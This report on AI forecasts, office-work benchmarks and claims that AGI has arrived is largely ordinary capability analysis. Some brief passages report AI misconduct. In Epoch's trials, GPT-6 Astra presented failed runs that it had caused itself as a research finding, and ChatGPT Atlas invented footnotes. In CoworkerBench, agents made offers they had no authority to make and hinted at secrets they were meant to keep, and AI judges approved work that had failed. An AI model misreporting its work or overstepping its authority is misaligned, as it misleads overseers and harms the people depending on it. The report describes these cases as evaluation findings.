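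In 2016, respondents expected it to take between 80 and 124 years to automate the job of an AI researcher, depending on the region where they had studied. Yet in 2023, respondents expected a machine to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. The difference is much too large to be explained by the seven years between the surveys. People apparently think of a job, or at least their own job, as much more than its main product.

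The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. AI researchers drawn at random from the same pool therefore gave dates of roughly 2040, 2057 or, when asked about full automation of labor, 2116, depending on the question.

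### How the forecasts for single tasks turned out

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, defined precisely enough to check ten years later. The dates below are the medians Grace and colleagues reported, counted from mid-2016.

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not yet achieved |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms, given a specification and examples | Mid-2024 | Achieved by about 2022 |
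| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more | Mid-2024 | Achieved in part |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions with a general-purpose robot | Late 2024 | No known success |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Achieved in 2020, on the standard set of 57 games |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism checks | Early 2026 | Achieved by 2023 |
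| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Achieved in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Mostly achieved in 2026 |

Respondents thought laundry was among the easiest tasks, but it is now almost five years past the date they forecast. The folding robots described earlier either work more slowly than people or still fail too often on harder items such as jeans. AI managed the essay about three years earlier than respondents expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got the top grade on the US history exam that includes essays and that American high-school students take for college credit.

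Telephone banking is the only clerical job on the list, and its outcome is the hardest to judge. The definition includes "many one-off tasks", such as explaining part of the bank's website, and language models are good at these. But in 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, then apologized and reversed the decision within weeks. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer the phones. This suggests that the forecast of mid-2024 was somewhat too early for the whole job, though about right for the simpler calls. However, one bank's mistake does not show that the technology cannot do the work, and voice systems have improved since.

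In mathematics, the forecasts were decades too late. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, where the best human got 90. Respondents in 2016 had expected this in about 2050. The 2023 survey added a harder task, solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. Respondents expected this to take 27 years. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, that month, three years after the survey.

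A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The survey's definition also required the machine to decide what to prove. People had supplied these problems, so the table entry is "mostly".

These dates mark a 50% chance, so good forecasters should expect about half of the tasks to be automated late, and one missed date proves little. The direction of the errors is more informative, because work with text, code and mathematics was automated earlier than forecast, in some cases much earlier, while work with objects was automated later. Frey and Osborne made the same mistake. They counted creativity among the main obstacles to automation and used mathematicians as their example of scientists it would protect, but gave restaurant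 cooks a 96% chance of being automated and roofers 90%. Even in 2023, when respondents named the occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, the largest number chose one in computing or mathematics.

The surveys' definition of HLMI covers every task, including wiring a house, which respondents in 2023 thought was 17 years away. HLMI therefore can't arrive until machines can do the tasks that take longest to automate. If those tasks are physical, machines might be able to do nearly all desk work long before then. The surveys didn't ask experts for a date for desk work alone.

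### Where expectations stand now

As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one. Sarma and colleagues compare it with other kinds of forecast, nearly all of which have shifted to earlier dates over the past five years. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and models that extrapolate from growth in computing power now centre on the 2030s. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected wait for AGI has fallen from about 50 years to about five, even under definitions that include some robotics. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

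These forecasts do not all concern the same event. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is closer to Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" than to "every task". This difference in definition partly explains the gap between the 2030s and 2047. It does not explain all the changes in the forecasts, because the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 while the wording stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still disagree widely.

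None of these methods has a good record, because almost no forecasts of AGI itself have come due, so nobody can say which forecasters are reliable. The company leaders know the most about unreleased models, but they also raise money by promising progress. Survey respondents have less at stake but were badly wrong about mathematics. Forecasters can also influence one another, so a shift in the same direction across several methods may be weaker evidence than it seems.

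Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for events that should change people's minds. One is an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which would count against forecasts of a long wait. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled human up to 27 hours about half the time. That is three or four working days, so the event has not happened yet, but METR also found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete projects of two working weeks about half the time in about six months.

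The 2023 survey predates all of this. Its respondents thought a Millennium Prize problem would take until about 2050, and many would presumably now give earlier dates for HLMI too. It is harder to guess how much earlier, because HLMI has to do "every task", and the robots needed for the physical tasks have improved much less than the programs that do mathematics.

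## How much office work can AI do in late 2026?

The leading AI systems in 2026 get most individual steps of office work right, but much of their finished work still isn't good enough for an employer to accept unchanged. Researchers can now test this by giving a system the work and grading the result, whereas in the 2010s they had to guess how much office work machines could do.

### How an agent works at a computer

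The systems in these tests are agents, meaning language models that can use tools. The model receives an assignment and a list of tools for tasks such as reading files, searching a mailbox or sending messages. It writes a request to use a tool, an ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. If a program offers no such tools, the agent works from screenshots, as OpenAI's Operator did. It clicks or types, then takes a new screenshot to check what happened.

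An AI agent can combine actions in a sequence that nobody planned. To move a meeting and tell everyone why, for example, it can find the names in the calendar entry, search the mailbox for the reason and write the messages. Siri and Alexa could combine actions only if a programmer had prepared the combination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar among the chores the model can do.

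### Trials on one employer's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to give three of his own tasks to AI agents, and all three attempts failed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the most clerical task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to the organization's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, using a browser extension, had trouble copying and pasting the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and invented the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho thought there was an even chance that an agent could do the whole job by about mid-2028.

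Epoch AI expanded the experiment in October. Researchers gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

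Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best-performing models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met an average of 65% of the items on the rubric that Epoch AI would use to judge an employee. They say that Epoch AI would still have rejected the models' work or asked for revisions on every task if a person had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were hard to notice. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the report would have been misled.

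Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees.

These trials are realistic because the graders judged work they do themselves, but 11 tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and hardly any are clerical. The choice of tasks also makes the scores look worse. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators remove each task that AI masters, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay low while AI does more and more of the work.

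### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers many more employers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or at least 25 hours each on average. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values them at $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human graders compare the agent's finished work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

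The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 8.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best rate is probably higher now.

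Part of the increase came from a better setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized its drafts. It capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average professional's fee. The client would also have had to identify the acceptable projects, about one in six.

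The index's projects include 3D models, architectural plans, graphic design, animation and audio, along with some data analysis and web applications, so most of it is not office work in the usual sense. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version looked good from a distance but had crudely rounded prongs. A low score on such projects is weak evidence that an agent cannot process invoices. The index does show that agents can complete some substantial paid projects from start to finish, and that the share they can complete rose about sixfold in less than a year.

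### Matching experts on single assignments

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from September 2025, is closer to clerical work. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, including customer service representatives, medical secretaries, rental clerks and shipping clerks. Experienced professionals wrote assignments based on their own jobs. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

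Epoch AI notes that by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Yet AI's effect on the economy was still muted, and Ho's trials with models of that generation had failed. He attributes this mismatch to how researchers build benchmarks. They want to run the same test quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with a definite end.

The trials at Epoch AI support Ho's view of the muted economic effects. Slow adoption could also cause them, but nobody at Epoch AI had to be persuaded to use the technology. A GDPval assignment includes the instructions and files that the worker needs, whereas a medical secretary has to find these, notice that a referral is missing and ring the right clinic. A model that matches an expert on the finished document has therefore not been tested on much of this work.

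Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize OpenAI's GDPval for choosing its occupations by their share of the economy. They would instead test the fields where the best models have the most effect, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their approach suits comparisons of the most advanced models, but OpenAI's is better for measuring how much ordinary paid work AI can do.

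### Tests on office software

Other benchmarks test whether an agent can operate the programs that office workers use. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Work | GPT-6 Astra | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Tasks in simulated business systems | 41.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating desktop software | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% |
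| Agents' Last Exam | Assignments from a broad range of occupations | 59.3% | – |

AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, a company that sells software for linking business programs. *AutoBuddy* (2026) explains that the test's simulated systems handle customer support, sales and finance, which makes it the most clerical of the three. It also has the lowest score. The best agent of September 2026 failed most of its tasks, and no earlier model had scored above 40%, according to a post that eChai Ventures reproduced. Test designers choose how difficult their tasks are, so the low score doesn't prove that updating sales records is harder than other computer work.

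On OSWorld 2.0 the leading models are closer together. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* puts Claude Opus 5 2.4 points behind Astra. Speed improved more than accuracy. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is slow when a customer is waiting, but matters less for updating records overnight.

### Simulated workdays

Clerical work involves more than completing separate assignments. In *CoworkerBench*, an agent does a job in a simulated organization for a day. It starts with a folder of background material, an inbox, a chat program and a calendar, and has to work out what needs doing. Other language models play its colleagues, each with their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations, from customer service to logistics, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement for the day.

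In one task, the agent acts as the programming director of a television station where a network broadcast has displaced a local show. It has to update the listings, inform its colleagues and deal with an advertiser whose commercial was due to run. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, did the whole job properly on one of three attempts. On the other two, it emailed the advertiser to offer a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, which it had no authority to do.

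The designers classified each requirement by what made it difficult.

| Requirement | Example | Met by the average model | Met by the three strongest setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Put the right times in the schedule | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organizational, apart from discretion | Get approval before making an offer | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | Keep a colleague's confidence | 61.3% | 74.1% |

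Agents often gave away a secret while refusing to tell it, for example by hedging in a way that made the answer obvious. Such hints accounted for 20% of the failures in the last row. When the models were allowed to reason for longer, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often.

People also found these tasks hard. Professionals attempted 27 of them, and most of the professionals used an AI assistant. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical requirements and 21 on organizational ones, but by only one on discretion, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison favors the agents because the people worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed and were new to the company, whereas an experienced secretary would already know which subjects the boss keeps private.

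The best agent's 68% success rate on single attempts could understate or overstate the share of office work that AI can do. The designers kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed at least once, so typical office work is probably easier. But each task lasts only one day in a small company, and the agent uses tools instead of a screen and never has to answer a phone.

A second test of this kind gave similar results. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports results from 56 simulated nine-hour days, each with 15 simulated colleagues and a 29-document handbook. An agent passed a day only if it did everything required and nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed less than 20%.

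Simulated companies are tidier than real ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticizes earlier tests because their simulated companies contained only the systems and data that the tasks needed, with no history of past operations. A real clerk looking for a contract may find four versions, two of them out of date.

### Can a second AI check the work?

A company could have a second AI check the first one's work. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved results, since agents tend to be too optimistic about their own drafts. But AI was much worse at deciding whether work was acceptable. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched that of human graders. When they used it on newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%.

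One of those projects shows how this can happen. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and produced an attractive picture with an image generator. To discover the problem, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which requires the same skill the agent lacked.

*CoworkerBench* found a different problem with AI judges. Its designers asked five models whether an agent had handled a day well, without telling them the specific requirements. Four of the five approved more than half of the days that the agent had failed. In the television example, the judges approved both days with the unauthorized offer every time they read them, often describing the offer and considering it correct. The judges did much better when they had a written list of requirements. An office could write such lists for routine work, but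 somebody would have to foresee what might go wrong.

### Long software tasks and short clerical ones

Results on software suggest much greater ability. In METR's November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes about half the time.

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. In METR's first study, in March 2025, the leading model had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio still applied, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to about seven hours at 80%. If the error rate were constant throughout a task, the horizon at 99% success would be less than half an hour.

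Estimates for very long tasks are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. It has since added more long tasks.

These software horizons are hard to apply to clerical work, which is harder to check automatically. Developers can train models by trial and error on millions of programming problems, scored by running the code, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a letter to an angry customer was tactful. METR's results show a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

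Clerical work also involves a lot of on-screen software use. Epoch AI reported in February that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on looking at a screen, although they were growing about as fast. If that ratio still held, a horizon of 27 hours for programming would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes for screen-based work.

The number of hours a task takes a person may be a poor guide to whether an AI agent can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

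### Which clerical tasks can agents do reliably?

The best agents are good at self-contained work on documents and data. They can extract figures from a set of files, update a schedule, make a standard chart, summarize a long correspondence or draft a routine reply. The technical scores on CoworkerBench and the chart task at Epoch AI are the most direct evidence for this. But the strongest setups still missed about one in 25 technical requirements, so an office would still want to check any work where a mistake would be expensive, such as a payment.

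Agents are less reliable at work that involves several programs, especially when they have to use the screen. For example, moving an article into a newsletter is tedious but easy for a person, while an agent can fail because one menu behaves unexpectedly, and it may not detect the failure. The low scores on AutomationBench suggest that agents still have trouble with business systems in late 2026, though the jump from 28.8% to 41.4% between two OpenAI models suggests that this may soon change.

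Tasks that require staying within one's authority or keeping information confidential are the hardest to delegate safely. An agent can write to a customer, but it may promise a refund that only a manager can approve. *CoworkerBench* gives some reason to doubt that greater capability alone will fix this. Across 15 models, general ability closely predicted performance on other requirements but only weakly predicted which models kept confidences. The evidence comes from only 36 requirements, and the strongest models did keep more secrets than the weakest. An employer can limit the damage by letting an agent draft messages and having a person send them.

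No one has yet tested agents on the full range of clerical work. The trials described here mostly give an agent one attempt, without the training and feedback period in Ng's Turing-AGI test. If a new clerk offered an advertiser the wrong slot, the sales manager would correct the clerk, who would probably not do it again. Tests that start afresh each day cannot show whether an agent would learn from correction in the same way.

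### Why have test scores not emptied offices?

Clerical employment was falling before AI agents could do office work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 19.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2019 and about 18.5 million in May 2023, when they made up roughly one US job in eight. Online booking, electronic records and the pandemic are more likely causes of that fall than language models, which few companies had begun to use. To detect an effect of AI in later figures, economists have to separate it from this older decline.

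The scores have risen much faster than any visible loss of jobs. Hong and colleagues argue that this is because work that meets 65% of a rubric still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, which can take nearly as long as starting again. On this view, employment will change little until AI reaches an employee's standard on a task, and then employers will hand over that task quickly.

Another explanation is that jobs contain more than the tasks researchers test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Ho expects that as AI takes over some tasks, the remaining ones will become more important. If AI could write good questions for a podcast, for example, he and his colleagues would spend more time asking follow-up questions during the recording. Jobs would then change a great deal before employers needed fewer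 people.

Slow adoption may also explain some of the gap. Companies have to connect agents to old software, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for errors. They may keep staff because they produce more paperwork when it becomes cheaper. Or they may reduce numbers by not replacing people who leave, which attracts less attention than layoffs.

If adoption is the main obstacle, enthusiastic organizations with few restrictions on AI should already have automated most of their desk work. Epoch AI is such an organization, but it had handed over only part of its basic chart-making. Epoch AI is only one employer, and its work is more demanding than most clerical work, but its experience suggests that the limits of the technology still explain much of the gap.

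## Has AGI been reached?

AI systems already meet the loosest definitions of AGI, which require only breadth or humanlike conversation. They do not meet definitions that require doing whole jobs, and nobody has tested them against many of the others. The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both said that AGI had arrived or was arriving.

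### The September announcements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

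Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Huang credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Huang also promised 400,000 more, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

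This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, but Fortune (2026) notes that Fridman had offered him a very unusual definition. Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026), though he conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero (R&D World).

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both men also had a commercial interest in the claim. Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

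Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman saw Astra's ability to operate a computer as a possible start of the AGI era. He told Stratechery that earlier agents needed a "connector", software that engineers had to write for each program, and that many programs could not support one. A model that works from the screen can in principle use any program a person can. This is a serious argument about breadth, and it applies directly to clerical work. But opening a program is only part of doing the work, and Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and more than half of those on AutomationBench.

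### Which of the proposed tests has Astra passed?

On September 10, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers had proposed since 1950. For the Turing test, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, which had already passed.

In 2001, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test as a test of creativity. To pass, a machine has to produce something that its designers cannot explain from their knowledge of how they built it. This suited programs made of hand-written rules. But nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces an ordinary paragraph, so the test, taken literally, is now too easy to mean much.

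Astra's other results are scores on benchmarks with no pass mark. It got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) when it could use tools. Few people could answer questions at the level of Humanity's Last Exam in more than one or two subjects, so the second score is better than it looks.

AI systems most clearly fail Nilsson's employment test. None could take over the manual jobs on his list, such as roofer's helper, so none could score 100%.

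Nobody appears to have tried Astra on several of the other proposed tests, including the coffee test, the robot college student test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine has to solve unfamiliar problems using whatever objects are in the room. The same is true of the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which sets a machine tasks in automatically generated environments and adapts to its speed and ability. Some of these tests would require a robot, but the Anytime test would not. Its results would bear directly on general learning, so their absence is a gap in the evidence.

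### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how few actions a solver needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

A language model handles a long game as a series of separate requests. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote down and lost the rest of its reasoning after each request. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model, which kept its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed the record when the game became long.

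Astra did well at these games by working out the rules and tracking the game in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded the turn number, where the player was, what they were carrying and which way they were facing in a single line. It scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with OpenAI's harness, but its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty was remembering what it had worked out.

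Which score to use depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with the standard harness.

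Even the lower score was a huge advance. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

Astra also learned with less experience than people needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The test's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. In the 2010s, DeepMind's DQN needed hundreds of hours to learn a game that people picked up in minutes, so Astra's result is strong evidence that machines can now learn some new tasks quickly.

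ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, and had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world. A high score therefore removes the objection that a low score would raise, but does not show that a system is an AGI.

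Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would probably never be a single test for AGI. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Someone probably could, but Walsh's standard was that a machine must match *all* human cognitive abilities. Most definitions require less, so a single odd weakness would not disqualify a machine under them.

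### Were language models already general in 2023?

Some researchers think these announcements came years late. Musser describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the chatbots of the day with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow, awkward to use and soon surpassed, but historians still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

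The argument that AGI has already been reached is strongest if "general" means the opposite of "narrow", since a chatbot needs only a new request to take on a new kind of problem. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He adds that models can now use other software for tasks they do poorly, such as exact arithmetic. On this view, machines were already general by 2023, and progress since then has made them better.

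The comparison with ENIAC is flawed because a chatbot will attempt any request but may not be able to fulfil it. A general-purpose computer gives the right answer to any calculation that fits in its memory, provided the program is correct and the machine does not break down. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had gaps in its breadth as well as modest skill. It scored zero on four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, whereas GPT-5 scored zero on only one. The claim that AGI had been reached was therefore a stretch in 2023, but it has become much easier to defend.

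### Are learning and originality still missing?

Two veterans of the movement that popularized the term AGI told Musser that current systems are not AGI. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects that they have to read the entire internet and use vast computing power even for simple questions. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person, read far less and still learn and reason much better.

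He is right about data, but he is describing a machine that learns better than people do, which is a higher standard than human level. How a system acquired its abilities also makes little difference to an employer who wants to know whether it can do the job. The objection matters more for new tasks, where the system may have little written material to learn from. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection for new tasks, at least for puzzles.

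Lasting memory is a harder problem. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training, and observed that agents had become far more useful once they could write things down. Brockman replied that it does not matter whether a machine stores what it learns in its weights or in a file of notes, as long as it adapts to what the user needs. He said that notes had already worked much better than anyone had reason to expect.

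Brockman is right that keeping notes is a legitimate way to remember, and good clerks do it too. But notes leave out a lot. Astra could solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its reasoning, but its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes, and those games are short compared with a job. Notes may also be a poor way to store skills. A new employee can write down that a certain client dislikes delays, but learns to write a tactful letter mostly by practising and being corrected.

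Ben Goertzel's objection, which he made to Musser after using Astra, was that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not have done himself, only faster. The second remark presumably referred only to the tasks he had given it, because a machine that could do everything an experienced researcher like Goertzel can do at a desk would satisfy most definitions of human-level AI. His claim about creativity is harder to maintain after the mathematical results of the same autumn.

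### What do the mathematical results add?

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow, came within days of the announcements, and the company released its 722 manuscripts a month later. A machine that proves something no person had been able to prove has come up with something new, however a creative spark is defined.

These results are excellent evidence of AI's level of performance. On the problems it solved, AI outperformed every human, which is the top row of the Levels of AGI grid. The results are weaker evidence of generality, partly because they came from more than one system. The AGI Society notes that a stronger, unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. Outsiders have not been able to test the stronger model on other kinds of work. The proof and Astra's skill at using a computer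 therefore can't be counted as one system's abilities.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Computers can also check code, but not most office work. Astra solved nearly all of the research-level problems on FrontierMath Tier 4 but fewer than half of the routine business tasks on AutomationBench. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty, but few people would have that combination of strengths and weaknesses.

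The mathematical results have some bearing on breadth. Deep Blue was built for chess, but Axios reports that Astra, a general-purpose model, helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Astra could also format a legal contract and book a tennis court. If general-purpose training can produce superhuman mathematics, there is less reason to think machines must specialize to excel.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

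Gary Marcus, the psychologist who predicted in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The objection is strong whatever Astra can do, because nobody can check a claim that AGI has been reached without a definition of AGI.

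Marcus had already committed himself to a test. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms set by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
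- Do the same for a new novel
- Write short biographies and obituaries without making things up
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
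- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if AI succeeds. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000), so he was very confident.

In a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks when Astra came out. That was a harsh assessment even then, and it looks harsher now. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to meeting the video game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is a difficult example of the checkable proof task. The judges might also accept the Navier–Stokes solution as a discovery of Nobel quality. But several tasks require a machine to succeed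 reliably or on almost any example, and a few impressive cases do not establish that.

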